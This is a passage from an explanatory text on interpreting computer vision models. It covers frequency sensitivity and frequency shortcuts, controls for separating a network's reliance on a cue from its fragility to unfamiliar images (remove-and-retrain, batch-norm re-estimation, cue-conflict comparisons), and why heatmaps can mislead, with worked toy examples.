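Networks may not all prefer the same frequencies. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity to different frequencies without adding noise. They calculated how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model, then took the Fourier transform of the result. The frequencies to which models were most sensitive varied with the dataset, training method and architecture.

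The effect of filtering also depends on the task. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes networks trained to identify which photo dataset an image came from. A network trained on grayscale images with the lower frequencies removed still reached 79.2% accuracy, and one trained on the low frequencies also did well.

### The band that people use

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used critical-band masking, a noise test from hearing research, to compare people and neural networks. Noise should interfere with recognition most at the frequencies the observer uses, so varying the noise's frequency reveals that band, which the researchers call a channel.

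"Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness" compares how 14 people and 76 networks classified photographs with noise added in different frequency bands. The networks included CNNs, vision transformers and adversarially trained models. The 1,100 ImageNet photographs, from 16 everyday categories, were converted to grayscale and reduced to 20% contrast so that strong noise wouldn't push pixels beyond black or white. The noise had one of four strengths and lay in one of seven octave-wide bands, centered at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Together with the images without noise, this made 29 conditions, each with fewer than 40 images. The people had no time limit.

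Total noise power was the same in every band. Natural images have about the same energy in every octave, so the ratio of noise to image energy was also about the same in each band. This avoids much of the imbalance in the error maps.

For each observer and band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities, with the bands numbered from 0 to 6. If σ is the width parameter of the curve and μ the position of its peak, then

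bandwidth in octaves = 2σ√(ln 4)

center frequency = 1.75 × 2^μ

The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height. For people it was 1.00 octave, about the same as in earlier studies of letters and striped patterns. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles per image, the range in which the researchers say human sensitivity typically peaks. The networks' bandwidths ran from 2.30 octaves (a fivefold range of frequencies) for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves (a 63-fold range) for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

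The difference between people and networks is large, but the exact widths are less certain. The widest band is about as wide as the whole range tested, and the thresholds could take only a few values because each noise level was double the one below. The images may also have widened the networks' bands. Gray, low-contrast photographs are unfamiliar to most networks, and if a network's accuracy is already close to 50% without noise, a little noise at any frequency will push it below the threshold, making the network appear sensitive to every frequency.

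Networks with narrower bands tended to choose shape more often on cue-conflict images. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias, and adding center frequency and peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%. People fit the trend, with the narrowest band and the highest shape bias.

Results from adversarial training make it hard to read this correlation as cause and effect. Subramanian and colleagues found that the bands of ResNet-50s widened with increasing amounts of adversarial training. But Kim and colleagues found that strong adversarial training greatly raised a ResNet-50's shape bias, so a wide band evidently doesn't prevent a high shape bias.

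Among the adversarially trained networks in the same series, those with wider bands resisted adversarial attacks better, which complicates the suggestion by Subramanian and colleagues that narrower bands might make networks more robust. Bandwidth, center frequency and peak sensitivity together explained 66% of the variation in resistance to these attacks.

### Frequency shortcuts

All of these tests treat a band as a unit, but a network may need only a few frequencies, scattered across several bands, to recognize a class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues call such a set a frequency shortcut. To find one, they removed each frequency in turn from all images of a class and measured how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, increased. They then kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal increased the loss most and deleted the rest.

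They applied this filter to test images of every class, not just the class they had used to choose the frequencies. For zebras, the true positive rate is the share of zebra images that the network labels "zebra", and the false positive rate is the share of other images that it labels "zebra". The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks trained on ten ImageNet classes.

| Class | True positives, full images | True positives, 5% of frequencies | False positives, 5% of frequencies |
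|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 4% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Siamese cat, after training with stylized images | 96% | 98% | 55% |

The researchers take high rates of both kinds as the sign of a shortcut, because the selected frequencies then often lead the network to give the same answer for images of other classes. But a network may also have a default answer for strange images. In the last row, it labels more than half of the images from other classes "Siamese cat", so part of the 98% may come from this default. The zebra result is more convincing, since the network answers "zebra" nearly seven times as often for zebras as for other images.

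A frequency shortcut can correspond to texture, shape or color. The researchers describe the shortcut learned for Siamese cats after stylized training as shape-based. The zebra network seems to have learned stripes, and it classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence. Changing the training images sometimes replaced one shortcut with another. AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of an image, lowered the true positive rate on filtered images from 80% to 16% for zebras but raised it from 54% to 88% for container ships.

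### How a shortcut can survive both filters

A low-pass and a high-pass test can both miss a frequency shortcut if the model needs only one part of it to classify an image. Suppose all zebra photographs contain one pattern at 10 cycles per image and another at 60, each with a strength of 1, and no other photographs contain either. A classifier adds the two strengths and answers "zebra" if the sum is greater than 0.5. Half of the test images show zebras. If a low-pass filter removes only the 60-cycle pattern, or a high-pass filter removes only the 10-cycle pattern, the sum for each zebra image is still 1 and accuracy stays at 100%. Removing both patterns lowers accuracy to 50%, because the classifier then never answers "zebra".

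| Frequencies kept | Sum for a zebra | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 100% |
| Below 30 | 1 | 100% |
| Above 30 | 1 | 100% |
| All except 10 and 60 | 0 | 50% |
| Only 10 and 60 | 2 | 100% |

The classifier uses two wave patterns and ignores everything else. After the two standard tests, an experimenter might still conclude that it recognizes the whole animal, because it seems to need neither coarse nor fine detail.

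Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues demonstrated this kind of redundancy with artificial images whose spectrum they divided into four bands. One class had a distinctive pattern of eight frequencies spread across the spectrum. Networks needed only part of this pattern, since they recognized the class about as well after the researchers removed two of the four bands.

Removing one frequency at a time can also miss important frequencies when they are redundant. In the zebra example, removing either pattern alone changes no answers, so neither would seem important. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore search for groups of frequencies. They divide the spectrum into large squares, keep random selections containing 60% of the squares, and measure which selections give the lowest loss for each class. They then divide the best selections into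 smaller squares and repeat. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies (0.6⁶) remain.

On the ten-class task, the group search found sets of frequencies that gave a true positive rate of at least 60% for six classes, compared with two for the older method. The rate for airliners was 88%, up from 8%. The search also made it practical to study all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which took about 220 hours instead of an estimated 8,500. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 sometimes found different frequencies that produced similar-looking stripes, so a search doesn't give a unique list of the frequencies a network uses.

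The researchers found shortcuts in both CNNs and transformers trained on the full ImageNet. The most extreme class was "window screen", which a ResNet-18 recognized in 66% of complete images but in 94% of images reduced to the selected frequencies. They conclude that the network relies mainly on those frequencies for this class. However, their criterion for a shortcut uses only the true positive rate. An image rebuilt from a few scattered frequencies can look like a mesh, so the network might label many filtered photographs "window screen" whatever they show. Measuring the false positive rate would show whether this happens.

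Networks generally recognized the classes with shortcuts better than other classes in new photographs, both ordinary and corrupted, where texture mostly survives. They recognized them worse in the artistic images of ImageNet-R. These results fit the researchers' belief that most of the shortcuts correspond to texture. However, a network that learns a shortcut may learn other features too. CCT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, had the most shortcut classes of the four models tested, yet it reached 57.7% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy.

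## Telling reliance from sensitivity to unfamiliar images

Suppose three classifiers each lose 10 percentage points of accuracy when an experimenter converts photographs of berries to grayscale. The first uses the berries' redness. The second uses their round outlines, which vanish in grayscale wherever red berries and green leaves have the same luminance. The third also uses outlines, and most of these are still visible, but gray images differ so much from its training images that its internal activity changes, and so do its answers. The experimenter therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether a classifier used redness to identify the berries.

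A loss of accuracy in a suppression test can therefore have three causes. The model may have used the suppressed property, the transformation may also have destroyed other useful information, and the model may be fragile under distribution shift. Their effects don't simply add up. For example, the toy cat-and-dog classifier loses accuracy only when a filter removes both texture and shape. If a texture filter also destroys shape, we can't attribute any particular share of the loss to texture.

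In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) question whether reliance and sensitivity to unfamiliar images are separate explanations for a drop in performance. They argue that the cause of a drop isn't ambiguous for a single trained model, because the experimenter changed the input and this changed the prediction. Asking how the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training. Their argument holds for the model's behavior on transformed images, but reliance concerns its performance on ordinary ones. A network could fail on every gray picture and still make no use of hue in a color picture.

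Hase and colleagues have their own objection to unfamiliar inputs. They describe a language model trained to judge single words as positive or negative. An experimenter measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank symbol that never occurred in the training data. The model had no data from which to learn an answer to that symbol, so its answer depends largely on its starting values and training settings. A vision model's answer to a gray photograph could depend on them too. Comparing several networks that differ only in their random seed is a rough check, since a loss that varies widely among them must depend partly on chance.

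### How large fragility can be

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted photographs from 16 everyday categories. Each network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on, but this training seldom improved performance on other distortions and sometimes made it worse. One network was trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It performed at chance level on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

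The researchers then trained two networks on a broad mixture of distortions, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise each time. These networks did well on all eight kinds of images in their training, but their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the noisy images still contained plenty of information about the class.

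Fragility explains only part of the gap of more than 55 points, however. The noise may also have covered fine detail that the broadly trained networks relied on and the specialized network had learned to do without. Fragility also varies with the transformation. Three standard ImageNet networks did about as well as people on grayscale images but much worse on blurred or noisy ones.

### How the method of removal changes the verdict

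*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a test's result depends on how the experimenter removes information. The experiments removed regions of the image instead of a property such as texture, but the problem is the same. A CNN needs a complete grid of pixels, so experimenters usually paint the unwanted region black. A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a separate list of numbers, called a token, so an experimenter can leave out some tokens and the network will compute its answer from the rest.

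Researchers removed squares of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more squares, a ResNet-50 increasingly answered "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers started with the squares a heatmap had scored least important. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its new answers had little to do with the original one. A small ViT kept its original answer much longer when the researchers dropped the squares' tokens instead, and when it did change its answer, it tended to choose a related class. An experimenter who used only black squares might conclude that the ResNet relies on almost every part of the picture.

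This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also gave the ViT images with black squares. It did worse than with missing tokens but much better than the ResNet, so both the network and the method matter. Filling the squares with an average or random color affected the ResNet about as much as black did. Blurring the squares affected it less, but people could still roughly make out the objects in completely blurred images, so blurring had not removed all the information.

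The method of removal also affected LIME, a popular way to make heatmaps. LIME hides many random sets of regions and fits a linear formula to estimate how much each region adds to the class score. When the researchers ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colors, the top-ranked regions for one color matched those for another barely more than random regions would. Blacking out the top-ranked regions changed the ResNet's answers no faster than blacking out random ones. When the researchers removed regions from the ViT's input by dropping tokens, its LIME heatmap identified the regions that mattered most to it. The ResNet's heatmaps did the same after the researchers retrained it on images with half of the squares blacked out.

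### Retraining on transformed images

Retraining on the transformed images makes them familiar, so it tests how much useful information they contain, not whether the original network used the property the transformation removed.

The best-known version is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to evaluate heatmaps. They replace the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest with the average color, in both the training and the test images, then train five networks from scratch and average their accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, they conclude that the heatmap found informative pixels.

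In a baseline test that removed 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the depleted images reached 63.53%, recovering 63 of the 76 points lost. Because the retrained networks may use different information from the original one, those 63 points can't simply be attributed to sensitivity to unfamiliar images and the other 13 to reliance on the missing pixels.

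A small experiment with artificial data in the same paper illustrates this. Each example has 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. Removing the other twelve quickly lowered the accuracy of a fixed linear model but not that of a retrained one. The fixed model probably did rely on those twelve features, although Hooker and colleagues treat its drop in accuracy as misleading because the features were uninformative. Their formula adds the same random disturbance, in different strengths, to all 16 features, so a linear model can use the twelve to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. The retrained model probably learned to cancel the disturbance with the remaining four.

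*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that remove-and-retrain (ROAR) results depend strongly on the images themselves. Song and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of 200 kinds of birds and retrained a network. It reached 62% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random but only 5% when they formed one random rectangle, although neither choice of pixels depended on a model. They also smoothed heatmaps with a Gaussian filter, which can't add information about the network. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, apparently because smoother heatmaps remove larger connected areas. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise says ROAR indicates the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model.

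Retraining can also overestimate the information left in the images. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give the model a new cue. If a heatmap marks the whole cat, removing those pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole. Grayscale conversion doesn't leave a hole like this, because it applies the same formula to every pixel.

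Fine-tuning changes a network less than training from scratch. Touvron and colleagues, for example, retrained only the final layers on small images. If accuracy recovers after such a limited change, the earlier layers were still passing on useful information. But the original final layers may have used different information.

A developer who hasn't yet built the model can also add altered copies of the training examples, so that the model is already familiar with such inputs when it's tested. Hase and colleagues tried this on text, adding a copy of each example with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets. The method can't show what an existing model relies on, though, because training on the extra examples may change that.

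### Re-estimating normalization statistics

Many CNNs contain batch normalization, a step that keeps the responses of each feature within a standard range:

normalized response = (response − μ) / σ

During training, the network records the mean and standard deviation of each feature. It normally keeps using these values to normalize responses after training, even if new images produce very different responses. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary photographs, but a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 on blurred ones. A response of 7 is high for a blurred image, but the values from ordinary photographs turn it into (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, which later layers treat as low. The values from blurred images turn it into (7 − 6)/1 = +1.

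An experimenter can calculate the new values from unlabeled transformed images without changing the network's weights. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues did this for a ResNet-50 on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, and accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network scored about 76% on ordinary photographs, so this recovered nearly a third of the lost accuracy. Even with batches of eight images, accuracy rose to 48.6%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reports a significant improvement from the same technique.

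Schneider and colleagues infer that the features the network relied on were still present in the corrupted images. This is better evidence about the original network than retraining would give, because the filters that detect those features haven't changed. But a transformation may weaken a property without removing it. If an image filter leaves faint texture, dividing by a smaller standard deviation amplifies the network's responses to it. The recovery could then come from the property the experimenter meant to suppress. Grayscale conversion avoids this problem because it leaves no hue or saturation to amplify.

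Re-estimation works only when the images have been changed in a similar way. When the researchers mixed different corruptions and strengths, it reduced the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Most suppression tests meet this condition because they apply one transformation to every image. Networks without batch normalization, including most vision transformers, need a different control. Re-estimation also gave no benefit in networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, perhaps because training on so much data had already made them robust to such changes.

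Accuracy may fail to recover even if the model doesn't rely on what the transformation removed. Re-estimating the means and standard deviations corrects only the average and spread of each feature. The transformation may also have changed how features occur together, which re-estimation doesn't correct, so the images can remain unfamiliar to the model.

### A control transformation that spares the property

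An experimenter can also make a different change of about the same size that leaves the property intact. To test for reliance on color, for example, they could darken the images until the average change per pixel matches the change from grayscale conversion. If darkening reduces the network's accuracy as much as grayscale does, the grayscale result is poor evidence that the network relies on color. If darkening doesn't reduce accuracy, a general sensitivity to altered images is a less likely explanation for the loss from grayscale. Burgert and colleagues used this kind of control for patch shuffling when they copied the grid lines onto unshuffled photographs.

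It is hard to decide when two changes are the same size. The two kinds of noise in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues look similar, but a network trained on one failed on the other. In the bird experiment, scattered pixels and a rectangle covered the same area but left very different amounts of information. Jiang and colleagues try to match transformations by how much class information they destroy, but transformations that destroy the same amount aren't necessarily equally unfamiliar. Many networks are trained on images with altered brightness but on few gray ones, so darkening may not reduce their accuracy even if they do worse on gray images entirely because those images are unfamiliar.

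### Two operators aimed at one property

If two transformations suppress the same property but have different side effects, a drop in performance under both is less likely to come from a side effect. Burgert and colleagues used patch shuffle and patch rotation to suppress shape, bilateral filtering and Gaussian blur to suppress texture, and grayscale and channel shuffle to suppress color. If a network performs worse under both texture filters, for example, the edges that bilateral filtering can add are probably not the only cause.

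This control can't rule out a side effect that both transformations share. Patch shuffle and patch rotation both create straight seams, so a network sensitive to seams will fail under both. Both may also produce images that are unfamiliar to the network.

Disagreement between the two transformations is also hard to interpret, because they may test different kinds of reliance. For example, the bird network that Singh and colleagues trained with channel switching was robust to wrong colors but still seemed to rely on color contrasts.

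### Photographs in which the cue is misleading

Lemons are usually yellow, but some are green and could pass for limes. If a network uses color to tell lemons from limes, converting the photographs to grayscale should lower its accuracy on yellow lemons and raise it on green ones. Fragility should lower accuracy on both. The experimenter can therefore compare the two losses:

cue effect = loss when the cue agrees with the label − loss when it disagrees

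A gain counts as a negative loss. If fragility lowers accuracy by the same number of points in both groups, the subtraction cancels it out. An increase in accuracy on green lemons would be especially good evidence of reliance on color, since unfamiliarity rarely makes a network more accurate. Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in most vision-language models, which did better on camouflaged animals when the color was removed.

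The two groups may differ in other ways, however. Green lemons may more often hang on a tree, partly hidden by leaves, which could make them harder to recognize in grayscale. A very low starting accuracy also makes the comparison unreliable. If the network recognizes only 3% of green lemons in color, fragility can lower its accuracy on them by at most 3 points, but might lower its accuracy on yellow lemons by 20, and the difference would look like reliance on color. Planted cues avoid much of this difficulty, because the experimenter decides which images contain the cue and can keep everything else the same.

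### Where the errors go

The wrong answers can also show which property a network uses. If it uses color, recoloring a photograph should shift its errors toward things of the new color, such as red things when the photograph is turned red. De and Pedersen saw this pattern in their recolored photographs.

Sensitivity to unfamiliar images can also cause errors to fall into a few classes, so that pattern alone doesn't show reliance. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image with strong uniform noise. Phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns in an image, led it to answer "dog" or "bird" instead. Nothing suggests that the network had been using a property of the original photographs that pointed to any of these classes.

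The transformation may also add evidence for a particular class. Black squares make a photograph look somewhat like a crossword puzzle, so the answer "crossword puzzle" is evidence of how the network responds to the squares, not of how it relied on the hidden regions. An experimenter should therefore predict which wrong classes the network will choose before running the test, then change the cue and check that the errors change to match. This works better with wrong colors than with grayscale, which doesn't suggest an obvious wrong class.

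### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a network classifies 76% of color photographs correctly and 70% of the same photographs in grayscale. The experimenter then trains the same architecture from scratch on grayscale photographs, and the new network scores 74% on grayscale test images.

The original network's relative accuracy is 70/76, or about 0.92, so it doesn't need color for most of the photographs it gets right. The retrained network shows that gray images contain enough information for 74% accuracy. Color therefore seems to add about 2 points for this architecture, although the experimenter would need several training runs to be sure that such a small difference isn't chance.

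All three figures fit two different explanations. The original network may always have used outlines and texture, in which case retraining only made gray images familiar. Or it may have relied heavily on color, and the new network learned to use texture instead because it had no color to learn from. The figures therefore don't show that the original network's reliance on color accounts for only 2 points and its sensitivity to unfamiliar images for the other 4.

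To decide between the two explanations, the experimenter divides 1,000 test photographs into 500 that a separate classifier using only color labels correctly and 500 that it labels incorrectly. The table shows what the original network's results might look like under each explanation.

| Original network | Color agrees: original | Color agrees: gray | Color misleads: original | Color misleads: gray | All: original | All: gray |
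|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly fragile | 78% | 72% | 74% | 68% | 76% | 70% |
| Relies on color | 92% | 74% | 60% | 66% | 76% | 70% |

The fragile network loses 6 points in both groups, so its cue effect is 6 − 6 = 0. The color-reliant network loses 18 points where color agrees with the label and gains 6 where color misleads, so its cue effect is 18 − (−6) = 24 points. At least 90 of its answers changed from right to wrong and at least 30 from wrong to right, so color affected at least 120 answers, twice the overall loss of 60.

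Grayscale conversion can also erase outlines, so equal losses in the two groups wouldn't prove that fragility caused the whole loss. If the original network has batch normalization, the experimenter can re-estimate the normalization statistics on gray images. If accuracy on these images then rose from 70% to 73%, at least half of the 6-point loss would be recoverable without restoring color or changing weights.

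## Why heatmaps of texture-reliant models still cover the whole object

A heatmap needs only one image and the trained network, whereas the controls for fragility need extra photographs, extra training or both. But a heatmap of a cat photo usually covers the whole cat whether the network relies on the cat's fur or its shape, so a viewer may wrongly conclude that the network recognized the shape.

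### How common heatmaps work

The simplest heatmap is the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the score a network gives to a class such as "cat" and x is the image. For each pixel, it measures how quickly the score would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added.

A gradient can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose the score rises by one point for each step of a pixel's brightness up to 100 and then levels off. At a brightness of 200 the gradient is 0, although the pixel has added 100 points. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x′, usually black, to the real one:

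IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the pixel gets an attribution of 200 × 0.5 = 100. The attributions of all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′). A simpler method, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the pixel value.

Class activation maps, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced, use the network's last layer instead of its pixels. In that layer, each feature k has a grid of responses, A^k. Many CNNs average each grid over its Z positions and multiply the result by a class weight w_k. Leaving out any constant term, the score is

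S = Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_ij M_ij, where M_ij = Σ_k w_k A^k_ij

The heatmap M is a weighted sum of the feature maps, enlarged to the size of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extends the method to networks with other final layers. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, and keeps only the positive values of the resulting sum.

### Three classifiers with the same heatmap

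Suppose a network adds up evidence from N small patches:

S = (1/N) Σ_p w · φ(patch_p)

Here φ(patch_p) lists the features the network finds in patch p, and w contains the weights of those features for the class. Each patch contributes the term w · φ(patch_p)/N, which an exact heatmap shows at the patch's position. If the network relies on fur, the term is large wherever there is fur. A cat has fur almost everywhere, so the heatmap covers the cat even though the network never uses its outline.

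The following example cuts a photograph of a cat into a 4 × 4 grid.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Left ear | Right ear | Wall |
| Wall | Left cheek | Right cheek | Wall |
| Wall | Chest | Flank | Wall |
| Floor | Front paw | Hind paw | Floor |

A fur model gives 2 points to every cell with fur. A parts model gives 2 points to a cell only if it contains the part that belongs there, such as the left ear at the top of column 2. Both models average the points over the 16 cells and classify the image as a cat if the average is above 0.5. The cat fills eight cells, so both averages are 8 × 2/16 = 1, and both heatmaps show 0.125 in each of those cells and 0 elsewhere.

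Now an experimenter shuffles the cells. The fur model still scores 1. Each part has a 1 in 16 chance of landing in its own cell, so the parts model's average score is 0.0625. It answers "cat" only when at least five parts are in place, which happens in fewer than one in 9,000 shuffles.

A stricter parts model might give 1 point if all eight parts are in place and 0 otherwise. The score then depends on the combination, so no cell has a share of its own. If the heatmap measures how much the score falls when the experimenter blanks out one cell, every cat cell gets 1 instead of 0.125. But researchers usually rescale heatmaps before displaying them, so this one would look the same as the other two. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, acknowledges that it does not address interactions between input features, and the arrangement of parts is such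 an interaction.

A third model uses only the average color. It subtracts each cell's blue value from its red value, averages the differences, and outputs "cat" if the average is above 40. The cat is orange, at (200, 120, 40), and the wall and floor are gray, at (120, 120, 120), so the score is 8 × 160/16 = 80. The gradient is 1/16 for every red value and −1/16 for every blue value, whether the cell shows cat or wall. The gradient map is therefore uniform, and it would be the same for any other photograph.

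Gradient × input gives a different picture. Each cat cell gets 200/16 − 40/16 = 10, and each gray cell gets 120/16 − 120/16 = 0, so this heatmap traces the cat too. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same values because the gradient is constant. Transformations easily separate the three models, assuming that the parts model recognizes the parts by their contours:

| Photograph | Fur model | Parts model | Color model |
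|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Cells shuffled | Cat | Not cat | Cat |
| Fur texture smoothed away | Not cat | Cat | Cat |
| Grayscale | Cat | Cat | Not cat |

The heatmaps would differ if the cat sat on an orange rug, because the color model's would then cover the rug as well.

### BagNets

BagNets are full-sized networks that add up evidence in this way. Brendel and Bethge built them by replacing most of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters, so that the 2,048 features at each position in the last layer depend on a patch of only 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels. The version with 17 × 17 patches reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet.

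Five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a complete bicycle would. Yet in heatmaps of ten randomly chosen test photographs, most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects or on distinctive parts, such as the eyes and legs of animals. Little of it lay on backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer. Someone who saw these heatmaps without knowing how a BagNet works could easily conclude that it recognizes whole animals.

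The highest-scoring patches gave more insight into which features a model used. A BagNet and VGG-16 both classified a photograph labeled "cleaver" as "Granny Smith", a green apple. The BagNet's heatmap highlighted a green cucumber, and its most predictive patches showed pieces of cucumber with edges like an apple's. This suggests that the BagNet used the curved edge, the green color or both.

Brendel and Bethge tested how closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets. They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method that keeps the Gram matrices described earlier but loses the arrangement of the object. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although they describe the scrambled images as much harder for people to recognize. These images may be easier for VGG-16 than shuffled patches would be, because the method preserves statistics of a network's own features. The method doesn't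 work for ResNets, which did poorly on finely shuffled patches in the suppression tests.

Another experiment tested whether ordinary networks simply add up evidence from separate regions. Brendel and Bethge covered parts of each image with squares of average color, first one square at a time and then all together, which hid about a quarter of the image. In a BagNet, if the squares are far enough apart, the evidence lost by covering them all equals the sum of the evidence lost by covering each one alone. VGG-16 came close to this for squares more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts.

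They also covered the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels with the highest heatmap scores, about an eighth of the image. The table shows the average probability the network still gave its original top class. A lower value means the heatmap's top-scoring squares mattered more. DeepLIFT is another method for dividing a score among the pixels.

| Heatmap used to choose the squares | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
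| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| BagNet with 17-pixel patches | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The BagNet's heatmaps were better at locating the regions that mattered to ResNet-50 than heatmaps computed from ResNet-50 itself, so the two networks evidently use many of the same regions. But they don't necessarily use the same properties of those regions, because ResNet-50 also combines information from distant parts of the image, which a BagNet can't do.

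### Coarse maps

Low resolution makes it even harder to tell texture from shape. ResNet-50's final grid has 7 × 7 positions, so each cell of a class activation map covers 32 × 32 pixels. A cat 64 pixels wide and tall might fill four cells, each containing both fur and part of the outline. A model that used only the fur and one that used only the outline would highlight the same four cells, and enlarging the map would blend them into one smooth blob.

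With a larger cat, the outline model might leave a gap in the middle of the map. This isn't certain because, as Brendel and Bethge point out, features in the last layer of an ordinary CNN draw on the whole image, so it is unclear how a position in the map relates to the pixels. A highlighted cell in a ResNet's map may contain evidence from elsewhere in the image, unlike a highlighted patch in a BagNet's heatmap, which contains the evidence itself.

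### Maps that resemble edge detection

Finer maps often show crisp contours, which can make a network look as if it relies on shape. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the last layer and working back. If a heatmap explains what the network has learned, randomizing the weights should change it a great deal.

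Gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately, but a bird's outline remained visible after several steps of randomization. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image itself appears in the map.

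In a second test, the researchers trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing whose labels had been randomly reassigned. The networks memorized over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Integrated gradients still produced maps in which the digit was clearly visible, and guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

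A one-dimensional version of the researchers' analysis shows how an arbitrary, untrained filter can produce an edge map. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, and the filter adds a pixel's two neighbors and subtracts three times the pixel itself. The network sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. In the flat regions, the filter gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 or 9 − 27 + 9 = −9, which both become zero. It gives 1 − 3 + 9 = 7 at the last dark pixel and 1 − 27 + 9 = −17 at the first bright pixel, so only the 7 contributes to the sum. The gradient map is therefore 1, −3 and 1 at the three pixels around the edge and 0 everywhere else.

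These results weaken some of the older evidence that CNNs recognize objects by shape. Geirhos and colleagues mention that this evidence included visualizations from deconvolutional networks, which often highlight object parts. Guided backpropagation builds on the deconvolutional method, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis that found both methods partly reconstruct the input image.

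*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing the test is only a necessary condition, so it doesn't solve the problem. The fur model's heatmap would pass because randomizing the model's weights would change it, but the heatmap from the original weights would still trace the cat.

### Sensitivity maps and transformed images together

Fine maps can still reveal a difference between two networks, particularly if one responds only near contours. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) compared SmoothGrad maps from ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. They chose SmoothGrad partly because gradient methods had passed the randomization tests. Maps from the adversarially trained networks were sparse and mostly followed contours, even on stylized images, while those from the ordinary networks were noisier and followed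 the objects less closely.

Zhang and Zhu then ran the same networks on transformed images. One transformation pushed every color value toward its minimum or maximum, which removes much of the texture but keeps strong contours. The table shows results for Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. The first row gives accuracy on ordinary photographs. The other rows give accuracy on transformed photographs, including only those that the network had classified correctly before the change. The undertrained network controls for the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy.

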